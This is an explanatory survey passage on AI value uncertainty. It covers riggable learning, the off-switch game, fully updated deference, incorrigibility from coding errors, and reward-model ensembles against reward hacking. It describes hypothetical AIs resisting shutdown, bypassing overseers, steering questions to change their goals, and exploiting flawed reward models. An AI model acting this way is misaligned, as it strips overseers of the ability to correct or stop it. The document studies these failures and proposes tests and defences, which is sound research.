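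Vallinder calls this awareness growth and distinguishes two forms. In refinement, the assistant splits an existing possibility into more specific ones, as when it realises that U1 could give priority to children or weight all patients equally. In expansion, it adds a new possibility, such as a function U3 that assigns value to quiet streets. Standard Bayesian updating covers neither, because it assumes a fixed set of possibilities. Vallinder thinks this matters especially in ethics, where people often reach better principles by thinking of ones they had not considered.

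One proposed rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old credences. If U3 is added with a credence of 0.2, U1 and U2 fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which preserves their ratio of 3 to 2. The rule does not determine what credence U3 should get, and the ratios should sometimes change. In a case that Vallinder takes from Stefánsson and Steele, a man sees his partner, who said she was working late, enter his best friend's house. He concludes that they are having an affair. Then somebody suggests that they are planning his surprise party. His credence in the affair should now fall by a larger proportion than his credence that she is overworked.

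The problem is still open. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew finds no satisfactory account. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) argues that philosophers must explain how the set of possibilities changes before they can say how credences should extend to the new set.

A designer could reserve some credence for the possibility that none of the candidate functions is correct. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (2022) concludes that an agent may do this but rejects the arguments that it always must. Critics object that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a possibility they don't understand. An AI would also need to know how its options score under the unknown function, and what behaviour that function predicts.

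The reserve can still warn the assistant that its model may be wrong. Suppose the assistant gives the reserve a credence of 0.01, and the reserve predicts clinics or parks with equal probability. If a resident then picks each option five times in ten choices, which neither U1 nor U2 makes likely at a β of 0.2, the credence in the reserve rises to about 0.44. After twenty evenly split choices, it reaches about 0.98. The assistant should then stop and consult its operators. It will not know whether a function is missing or β is too high, but in both cases its earlier conclusions were unsafe. Without the reserve, it would remain sure that either U1 or U2 was right, and might not see any need to accept correction.

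Another suggestion is never to let a credence reach zero. For functions already on the list, a credence that starts above zero will stay above zero, because the noisy-choice formula never gives a choice a probability of zero. Some people want a fixed floor instead, so that no plausible morality loses its influence. But if the floor is 0.05 and U2 has a value weight of 100, parks will beat clinics by 50 to 9.5, however strong the evidence for U1 is.

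A floor also makes learning riggable. Suppose the assistant's credence in U2 is at its floor of 0.05, and it watches one more resident choose. If she picks clinics, the credence stays at 0.05. If she picks parks, which the assistant expects with probability 0.16, the credence rises to 0.28. Observing another choice therefore raises the expected credence in U2 from 0.05 to about 0.086, so an assistant that would find U2 easier to satisfy has a reason to keep asking residents to choose.

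### Testing a learning process

Unriggability concerns averages, so a developer can test for it experimentally. The assistant could choose its own questions in half of a large set of comparable cities and ask randomly selected questions in the rest. If its final credence in U1 averages 0.75 where it chose and 0.6 where it didn't, it is either choosing questions to get particular answers or misjudging how people respond to them. The developer should repeat the test with different payoffs, because of the relabelling theorem. Another test is to offer the assistant a question whose answer it already knows, with a small penalty for asking. If the assistant asks it, it is accepting the penalty in order to change its goal.

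Checking for equal averages would not detect the chess player that swaps its reward functions. To detect it, the developer needs cases in which the right answer is known independently, such as the building game in which each player has a blueprint. The AI's credences should be calibrated in these cases, including when it had a chance to influence the players. Because the goals are known, the developer can also see what mistakes people make in pursuing them, although people may make different mistakes when they choose their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann add that examining the inner workings of a mind can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. A poker player who calls a bet may want the money and be judging by the cards, or she may want her opponent to win and be judging by his confidence. An observer could tell which from her decision procedure, if the observer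 knew what its parts represent.

The developer can test whether the alarm detects a missing function by leaving the right one off the list. In the carbon tax example, the government has no cases where the right answer is known, so tests could show that an AI advising it does not steer its inquiries towards a convenient theory, but not that those inquiries lead to the right one.

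## Whether uncertainty about values makes an AI accept correction

People may discover that an AI has learned the wrong values only when it starts acting on them, and then need to stop it. An AI with almost any fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Russell and his colleagues argue that uncertainty about values can remove this reason, because if an AI is unsure what people want, somebody reaching for the off switch is evidence that it was about to do something they don't want. Critics think this effect wears off as the AI learns.

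### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard model of the problem. An AI is considering an action worth U to a human. She knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first and can act at once, bypassing its off switch, announce the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

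| AI's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average weighted by the AI's credences. The left side is the value of waiting, because the human picks the better result in each case. The right side is the best the AI can do alone, without knowing whether U is positive. The gap is the smaller of the expected harm she would prevent and the expected benefit she would allow, so it is above zero whenever the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative.

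Suppose the planning assistant, with credences of 0.6 in U1 and 0.4 in U2, could sell a park to extend a clinic. The sale is worth 10 if U1 is right and −10 if U2 is right. Selling at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the assistant instead defers to a city official who knows which function is right, she will allow the sale under U1 and block it under U2, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring to her therefore raises the expected value by 4.

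This works only if her choice depends on U and the AI treats it as information about U. If the switch were pressed at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the value of acting or of switching off, whichever is higher.

### How much doubt, and how reliable a human

The official may also make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, so the assistant waits only if q is below 0.4. With a credence of p in U1, where p is at least 0.5, it waits only if q is below 1 − p. When the two possible stakes are equal, the assistant therefore defers if it thinks the official is less likely than itself to be wrong.

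Suppose the official errs 12 per cent of the time, like the resident with a β of 0.2. At a credence of 0.6, the assistant waits. A resident then picks clinics, which raises the credence to 0.92. Selling the park immediately is then worth about 8.3 and waiting about 8.0, so the assistant sells without asking. It defers only while a stop order could change its decision, and here an order from the official would only cancel out the resident's choice and return the credence to 0.6, at which the sale still looks worthwhile.

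As in the signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues, an AI that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this isn't always bad. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has a reasonable estimate of what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

They also work out the trade-off for an AI whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

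Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

where π′ is the rate at which the chance of permission rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. More doubt about U makes waiting more attractive, and a strong expectation in either direction makes it less so. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds a similar pattern when an AI is unsure which of two games it is playing against another agent. The boundary between asking and not asking is almost a straight line between the AI's uncertainty and its belief that the human is irrational.

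In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less able to pick an action worth proposing, especially when it had more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making an AI as uncertain as possible. Perfect obedience can also make an AI less useful. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that, when people are not perfectly rational, an AI that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions.

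The game also assumes that it is played only once and that consulting the human loses nothing. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) argues that small changes to these assumptions, or to the human's rationality, can produce an AI that does not defer. In the park example, when the assistant's credence is 0.92, consulting an official who never errs raises the expected value by only 0.8 compared with acting at once. If waiting delays the clinic and so lowers the value of the outcome by 1, the assistant won't wait. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating deference as a matter of degree, since imperfect deference may still prevent the worst outcomes.

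### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything the AI knows. This poorly describes the case that worries people most, in which a powerful AI has far more information than its overseers. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each player private information and found that an AI may bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its goal.

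In one example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. Both players know the payoffs, so neither is mistaken about values. The AI bypasses the human because she can't see whether the code is legacy or modern.

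Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, and never needs to defer if the reverse is true. Between these extremes, the AI may defer less as the human learns more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always waits if the human can see only the first digit. If she can see the full version number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. This is partly because waiting gives the human information. If the AI waits for only one type of code, she can tell which type she is being asked about and use her extra knowledge to decide.

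Letting the AI send messages to the human also has mixed effects. If it can tell her everything it has seen, it can always defer to her. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can take it from always deferring to almost never deferring. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise. They also point out that a higher payoff may not be better for the human if the payoff function leaves out some of what she cares about. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves that an AI in an assistance game will shut down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to, but only under certain conditions, including that the AI knows what she observes.

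### Fully updated deference

In the original game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to the whole approach, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended that objection.

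The version of the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) begins with an AI that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It gives each of these three value functions a credence of 1/3. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmers rush to the off switch. The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips and raises its credence in each of the other two value functions to 1/2.

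The AI could carry on regardless, switch to red paperclips, switch to staples, make some of each, or let people turn it off and pursue what they want themselves. Let m be the mixed outcome, and let v_R and v_S be what people would achieve on their own if red paperclips or staples, respectively, were right. Shutting down is better than making the mixture if

½ · U_R(m) + ½ · U_S(m) < ½ · U_R(v_R) + ½ · U_S(v_S)

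Suppose the AI could achieve 10 if it knew which function was right, while the mixture is worth 5 under both. People working alone would achieve 7, so the AI lets them turn it off, even though it is better at making things than they are. More candidate functions give it a stronger reason to do so. With 100 equally likely kinds of object, an even mixture would be worth only 0.1 under each function. The argument so far supports Russell.

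But the AI has a sixth option, which is to stay on, find out which function is right and then maximise it. If the AI can learn this reliably and without losing any value, the option is worth 10, compared with 7 for shutting down. It is still better than shutting down if the AI expects to identify the right function more than 70 per cent of the time. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything. Arbital adds that the AI would also resist changes to its prior, since a different prior would lead it to a different final function.

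This argument assumes that the AI can learn what people know while refusing to let them stop it, that it looks far enough ahead to see the benefit, and that it expects to do better with that knowledge than people would do after a shutdown. The last assumption may not hold, because people might restart a corrected version of the AI and achieve far more than 7. The resistance is harmful only if the function the AI finally settles on is also far from what people really want.

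The off-switch theorem still holds in this example. The AI could announce that it plans to stay on and learn, then wait for permission. A human who was rational by the standards of the AI's candidate functions would agree, because 10 is more than 7. If the programmers press the switch anyway, the AI will conclude that they are making a mistake. It resists because it expects people to pursue something that only roughly matches the right function, and this expectation conflicts with the theorem's assumption that the human is rational.

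Arbital argues against trying to prevent the sixth option by making the AI believe that it can't learn which function is right. Deference depends on people acting differently according to which function is right, and an AI that believes they do can learn by watching them. If people would take the same action whichever function was right, and that action worked well under every function, the AI could probably find one that worked even better. If no observation could resolve the uncertainty, the AI would maximise the average of the functions, as in Arbital's sealed-coin example, and would have no reason to consult anyone.

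Designers want an AI that treats an attempt to stop it as evidence that its own reasoning will go wrong, even after it has taken that attempt into account. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die whether he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo. Some decision theories can represent the man's position, but nobody has shown how to turn it into a design for an AI.

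### Whether the prior is to blame

Astral Codex Ten relays an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell says the AI's plan in the example is to do nothing and keep observing. He sees no problem with this if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If it isn't, for instance because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway, the AI has a reason to ask permission. Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops observing when it expects no more useful evidence, which can be long before it is certain. It can predict when this will happen and will protect itself until then. Russell's answer doesn't address what the AI does after it stops observing. Whether it then waits for approval depends on whether it still estimates that people are less likely to be wrong than it is.

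Russell mainly objects that the example assumes a terrible prior. An AI could become sure that people want paperclips only if it had ruled out nearly everything they do want. Other defenders of the approach add that if an AI gives the true function some credence at the start and reasons well, but still concludes that shutting down would be worse for people than staying on, it is probably right and there is nothing to correct. On this view, the example shows the danger of a bad prior, which would threaten almost any design, rather than a defect in uncertainty itself.

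Sceptics can accept this diagnosis and still reject the approach. They wanted an AI that would accept correction in case its prior was bad, but uncertainty provides this protection only if the prior is good. Designers must still find a learning rule that leads to the right values once all the evidence is in. This is hard because a person's values cannot be inferred from her behaviour without a correct model of how she chooses, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Some who accept the objection hope that AI systems will be far from having all the evidence for a long time, and that researchers will develop better models of human choice before that point, in which case uncertainty could be a useful stopgap.

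Yudkowsky agrees that an AI with the right values would not need to defer, but he objects that giving an AI the right values is a different problem from building one that people can correct. An AI that has learned the right values and one that has confidently learned the wrong ones may both refuse to shut down, for the same reasons, which seem good to both, so people could not tell from the refusal which one they had built.

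Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about small errors. Russell considers a prior that excludes the true function but includes one close enough that maximising it would give people at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had. That would probably be much better than people could manage alone. But a function can be nearly right in another sense and still be disastrous to maximise. If it scores 999 of 1,000 plans correctly but gives the top score to a catastrophic one, an AI that maximises it will choose that plan. Yudkowsky expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write down to end up far from human values.

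*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error can remove an AI's incentive to shut down. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the AI thinks the two equally likely. One AI in ten has a sign error that changes the risky reward to 2 + 52θ. The faulty AI is still uncertain about θ, but it scores the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. In 5 per cent of cases, the AI is faulty and θ is 1, so the true result is −50. This lowers the expected value by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can add, since no outcome is worth more than 2.

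Adding an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty AI considers no value of θ under which stopping would be worthwhile. If programmers hard-code it to obey a shutdown command, the human can recommend the safe action and shut down any AI that ignores her. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the AI will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working AI shut down when it should not. Setting the reward equal to what the AI would have gained by continuing makes it indifferent between continuing and shutting down, so it will avoid the switch if doing so brings even the slightest benefit.

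An AI may also be unable to detect its own error. Milli and colleagues proposed that an AI should follow orders at first, and keep following them if its model predicts them badly. Carey imagines an AI that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order perfectly, so it passes this test and then chooses the bad action indefinitely. If the good action were shutting down, the AI would ignore every shutdown command. Carey recommends giving the AI a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, and designing the AI so that it has no incentive to remove or avoid the module even when the rest of its code is wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one.

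### Deference as a separate goal

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that helps show what a different solution would have to change. The theorem assumes that an agent's preferences between two options don't depend on what else is available, that its preferences are transitive, and that it cares about tampering with its off button only because of what results. Such an agent will prevent people from pressing the button whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed. An AI that has finished learning and wants to get on with its task has this preference. According to *The Veto Variable*, Thornley proposes giving the AI incomplete preferences that leave it neutral between longer and shorter runs, which requires no uncertainty about its objective.

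*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead proposes rewarding deference itself. The AI's score has five separate terms, which reward, in order of priority, waiting for the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The deference term is 1 if the AI waits and −1 if it acts without permission or switches itself off. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights on deference, truth, low impact and the task are 43, 22, 21 and 1. Acting without permission lowers the deference part of the score by 86. The AI could gain at most 85 in return (44 from truth, 21 from low impact and 20 from the task), so it waits.

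Nayebi proves that in a one-step game, an AI with suitable weights on the terms of its utility function always waits for the human, however irrational the human is and whatever each player knows. This avoids the effects that Garber and colleagues found, and the result holds whether or not the AI has finished learning about the task. The terms still add up to a single number, so waiting takes priority over the task only because the task term has a limit.

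The guarantee is much weaker over many steps. Nayebi's proof requires every safety margin to exceed 2 · B_max · γ / (1 − γ). Here B_max is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible task score, and γ is how much a reward one step later counts relative to an immediate one. The smallest margin is at most the fourth weight, and B_max is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, and an AI that discounts later rewards that steeply is far too short-sighted for most long tasks.

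Nayebi also proves that deferring and doing good are logically independent. An assistant that always waits for an official's approval will sell every park if she carelessly approves every sale. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human stops any action she expects to be worse than shutting down, and that shutting down at the start is not harmful on average. The AI must also learn from its training data what counts as waiting, lying or causing irreversible effects. An error in what it learns could undermine deference, as a sign error does in Carey's game, although Nayebi shows that small errors in the one-step game produce only a small chance of failure.

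### What would settle the dispute

Astral Codex Ten says the main question is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Somebody could vindicate Russell by proving that some usable prior and model of human choice lead an AI to roughly the right values, even when people make realistic mistakes. The proof would have to bound how much people lose when the AI maximises its final estimate, because it is not enough for the estimate to match their values on most outcomes. Yudkowsky's objection would fail if somebody designed an AI that still let people stop it after it expected to learn nothing more, without giving it a separate goal of deferring to them.

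Experiments with simple agents could test Yudkowsky's argument. Researchers could leave the right function off an AI's list of candidates, let it learn from people's behaviour, and give it the option of blocking its off switch while it learns. If he is right, the AI should defer less as its credences settle, and an AI that plans further ahead should start resisting sooner. Reserving some credence for missing functions might keep the AI willing to wait, but not if the missing function predicts the same choices as U1. In that case the planning assistant would be just as confident, and the official could stop the sale of the park only if the assistant deferred for reasons other than uncertainty.

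## Whether to average over reward models or to act cautiously

Unlike the planning assistant, a language model in training usually has no list of candidate value functions with a credence in each. Developers train a network called a reward model to score the language model's replies. The standard method uses only one reward model, which gives no indication of how uncertain its scores are. To represent this uncertainty, developers can train several reward models, or one that outputs an uncertainty estimate with each score. They then have to decide whether an uncertain score should count for less.

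### How a single reward model goes wrong

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and the reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, usually under the Bradley-Terry model. Developers then train the language model's policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, π_ref is the language model before this stage, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from it. In this section β is the strength of that penalty, not the reliability of a person's choices. The best policy is

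π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that leaves the language model alone. It generates n replies and returns the one with the highest score.

The exponential makes errors in the score dangerous. If the reward model overrates a reply by 1, the reply's weight in the policy rises by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a term of this form governs how much true reward the policy loses by following the flawed score. In practice, the true quality of the replies often improves and then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. A reward model can fit all the comparisons it was trained on and still fail this way, which is why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward hacking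 as a problem of deciding with a misspecified model.

### Ensembles, Bayesian layers and networks that output a distribution

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same job. The mean of their scores is the reward estimate, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty. Members may start from different random seeds or learn from different resamples of the comparisons. Versions that need less compute share one language model and train only a small network on top of it, or a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter, for each member. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times, switching off random parts each time, and treats each run as a member.

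The ensemble's members also need a common zero. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so one member could add 5 to its score for every reply to a prompt without changing any of its predictions. The members would then seem to disagree when they did not. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this with a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Moral theories with arbitrary zero points raised the same difficulty, but these members share a task and a dataset, so a common zero is easier to defend.

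Bayesian methods put a probability distribution over a reward model's weights. Most apply it only to the last layer, where the score is θ · z. The vector z is the network's internal description of the prompt and reply, and θ is a list of weights. Training finds the most probable θ, and the Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around it. In a simplified version that *RewardUQ* (2026) tests, the uncertainty of a score is

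u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over all the comparisons, with z⁺ for the preferred reply and z⁻ for the other, and λ is the strength of the prior. Suppose z has two features, λ is 1, and the data contain 99 comparisons in which the replies differ only in the first feature, by one unit. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A unit of the first feature adds an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, and a unit of the second adds 1, because the data contain no comparisons between replies that differ in the second feature.

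A network can also output a distribution directly, for example as a mean and a variance for each reply's score. Some networks learn quantiles instead, which can represent scores that cluster around two values.

### Scarce data and divided people

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) associates the variance that a network outputs with ambiguity in the human data, and the Bayesian posterior with uncertainty in the reward model itself. More data reduces only the uncertainty in the model.

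Suppose two reward models each give reply A a 0.5 chance of beating reply B. In a second case, one model gives A a 0.9 chance and the other gives it 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, and the total variance of the outcome is 0.25. In the first case, all of the variance lies within each model's prediction, since both models predict that people are split. In the second case, 0.16 comes from the difference between the models and only 0.09 from within them, so more comparisons would probably help.

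An ensemble can therefore fail to detect a deep conflict of values. If half of a city's residents hold U1 and half hold U2, then after 100,000 choices between clinics and parks, every member of the ensemble will give the two options nearly equal scores. The ensemble will show little uncertainty that clinics and parks are about equally good, although almost no resident thinks so. *RewardUQ* states the underlying assumption: a single fixed reward function generates the comparisons, and any inconsistency is noise in the labels.

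*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces a reward when either the reward models in an ensemble or the human annotators disagree. The case for this is weaker when the disagreement is among annotators. A reply that the models cannot score reliably may turn out to be bad, but when annotators disagree, it is already clear that some people like the reply and others do not. Reducing its reward favours replies that nobody objects to, which is a judgement about whose values should count.

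### Averaging inside the exponential

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives two ways to reduce a distribution p over a reply's reward to a single number that can replace r in training. The two methods treat uncertainty in opposite ways.

The first treats training as inference. Imagine an event called success, which has probability exp(r/β) when the true reward is r, with all rewards shifted so that the highest possible is 0. If r is uncertain, the probability of success is the average of exp(r/β) over p. Taking π_ref as the prior over replies and updating on success gives

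π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · E_p[exp(r/β)]

Matching this to the standard form of the best policy shows that the effective score is

r̃ = β · log E_p[exp(r/β)]

For a Gaussian reward with mean μ and variance σ², the average inside the logarithm is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

r̃ = μ + σ²/(2β)

The policy gets a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose β is 0.5, one reply is certainly worth 2, and another has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1. The uncertain reply scores 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and wins, because the exponential counts a possible high reward for more than an equally likely low one. (A Gaussian has no highest value, so the story about success is only informal here, as Hahami and colleagues acknowledge.)

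This first answer is Bayesian, but it does not maximise expected value. The KL penalty does not depend on r, so averaging the whole training objective over p replaces r with μ. This is the collapse to an average reward function described earlier, and it gives uncertainty neither a bonus nor a penalty. The first answer's bonus comes from interpreting exp(r/β) as a probability of success, and someone can accept Bayes' rule without accepting that interpretation.

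The second answer imagines an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q but pays for moving away from p:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

The adversary's best choice weights each possible reward by exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Putting this choice back into the formula gives

r̃ = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

and for a Gaussian

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

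The uncertain reply now scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and loses to the reply worth 2.

Hahami and colleagues show that the cautious formula includes three rules that developers already used. It approaches the mean of the ensemble as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. If the scores are Gaussian, it subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Developers used to tune that multiple by hand, but the formula sets it at 1/(2β).

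That setting rests on strong assumptions. The distribution p has to be roughly Gaussian, and its variance has to track how wrong the reward model is. The β that limits the adversary must also equal the β that keeps the policy near π_ref. Hahami and colleagues equate the two for simplicity but say they can differ, so the derivation supports subtracting some multiple of the variance much better than it supports this particular multiple. They report no experiments, only an illustration with ten invented reward models. Many ensembles have five members, and at that size the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

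### The worst case and the worst fifth

Conditional value-at-risk is another cautious rule. It takes the average over the worst outcomes, such as the lowest 20 per cent, and ignores the rest. Chan and van der Schaar mention work from 2020 that applied it to a distribution over rewards in order to limit possible losses. Suppose ten reward models score three replies:

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Average of the lowest two | Lowest score |
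|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | eight 10s and two 0s | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | nine 7s and one 1 | 6.4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | ten 3s | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Averaging chooses A, conditional value-at-risk at 20 per cent chooses B, and the worst-case rule chooses C. The worst-case rule rejects B because one model gives it a low score, even though the other nine score it much higher than C. Conditional value-at-risk averages the two lowest scores, so here it accepts an option with one low score but not one with two. With only five models, the lowest fifth is a single model, so conditional value-at-risk and the worst-case rule would always make the same choice.

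The variance formula can also score a reply too low. Reply A's variance is 16, so with β at 0.5 its score is 8 − 16 = −8, although no model rates it below 0. The exact cautious formula gives about 0.8. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because the other features of the distribution are too hard to estimate from a few members. They suggest conditional value-at-risk when extreme scores are common.

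### How good the uncertainty estimates are

All these rules need a trustworthy measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to measure it: an ensemble of 20 small networks on a shared language model, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 runs, and the Bayesian last layer. The researchers trained them on three sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, starting from language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They tested all four methods on a separate benchmark, RewardBench.

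Each method gives every reply an interval around its score. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two replies do not overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

C_T / (T + 0.2·F) − C_F / (F + 0.2·T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and C_T and C_F are the numbers of each that are confident. If a reward model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 50 of them confidently, and makes 4 confident mistakes, its score is 50/84 − 4/36, or about 0.48. At this accuracy, making one more mistake confident instead of unsure lowers the score 2.3 times as much as making one more correct answer confident raises it.

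A separate measure, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the predicted probability that people prefer a reply and how often they actually prefer it. A second calibration error uses the interval's bounds and counts only cases where the actual frequency falls outside them.

The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that leave the language model fixed did much better when it had already learned to score replies, in this case from about 26 million comparisons. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration errors mostly stayed below 0.10 for the predictions and 0.04 for the bounds, but the error for the bounds rose sharply when the ensemble of small networks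 was used with a general-purpose model of 32 billion parameters.

The ranking depends partly on how wide the researchers made the intervals. They used two standard deviations on each side for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout, but half a standard deviation for the Bayesian layer, and narrower intervals produce more confident predictions of both kinds. They did not train any language model against these estimates. Good calibration on a benchmark is evidence of good calibration on similar replies, but weaker evidence for the strange replies that a policy produces when it is optimized for high scores.

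### What happens when a policy optimises against an ensemble

Two studies from 2023 optimised against ensembles. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its preference labels, sometimes flipping a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

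With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 replies per prompt, ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with flipped labels. With clean labels, averaging worked about as well as the cautious rules. With flipped labels, quality eventually fell as n grew under averaging, but not under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

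The flipped labels also made the ensemble members disagree much more from the start. Strong disagreement can therefore come from noisy feedback as well as from too little feedback, and a developer who sees it cannot tell which is the cause.

Coste and colleagues used a neural network as the judge, and their ensemble members shared their pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from text. Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons made by people and varied the pretraining. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different replies out of 16 more than half the time, on both the summarising and the dialogue task.

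Ensembles with varied pretraining did best. On a summarising task, replies chosen by such an ensemble beat the original model's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same data scored the replies, so these figures may be too high. Averaging usually did best or close to it, and the worst-case rule generally did worse than the others. Cautious rules did slightly better than averaging only with the smaller reward models on the summarising task.

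Some failures persisted under every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to be helpful, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became short and omitted numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these habits highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Models trained on the same examples can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when they are far from the training data.

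Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble of n independently trained members grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would get using the members' expected score, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The errors therefore disappear if the expected score is right, but if all the members share a bias, the policy converges on that bias. For example, if each member's error has a shared part with variance 1 and an independent part with variance 4, averaging five members cuts the error variance from 5 to 1 + 4/5 = 1.8, but no number of members can bring it below 1. A variance penalty does not help with the shared error, because the spread among the members reflects only the independent part.

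### When caution helps and what it costs

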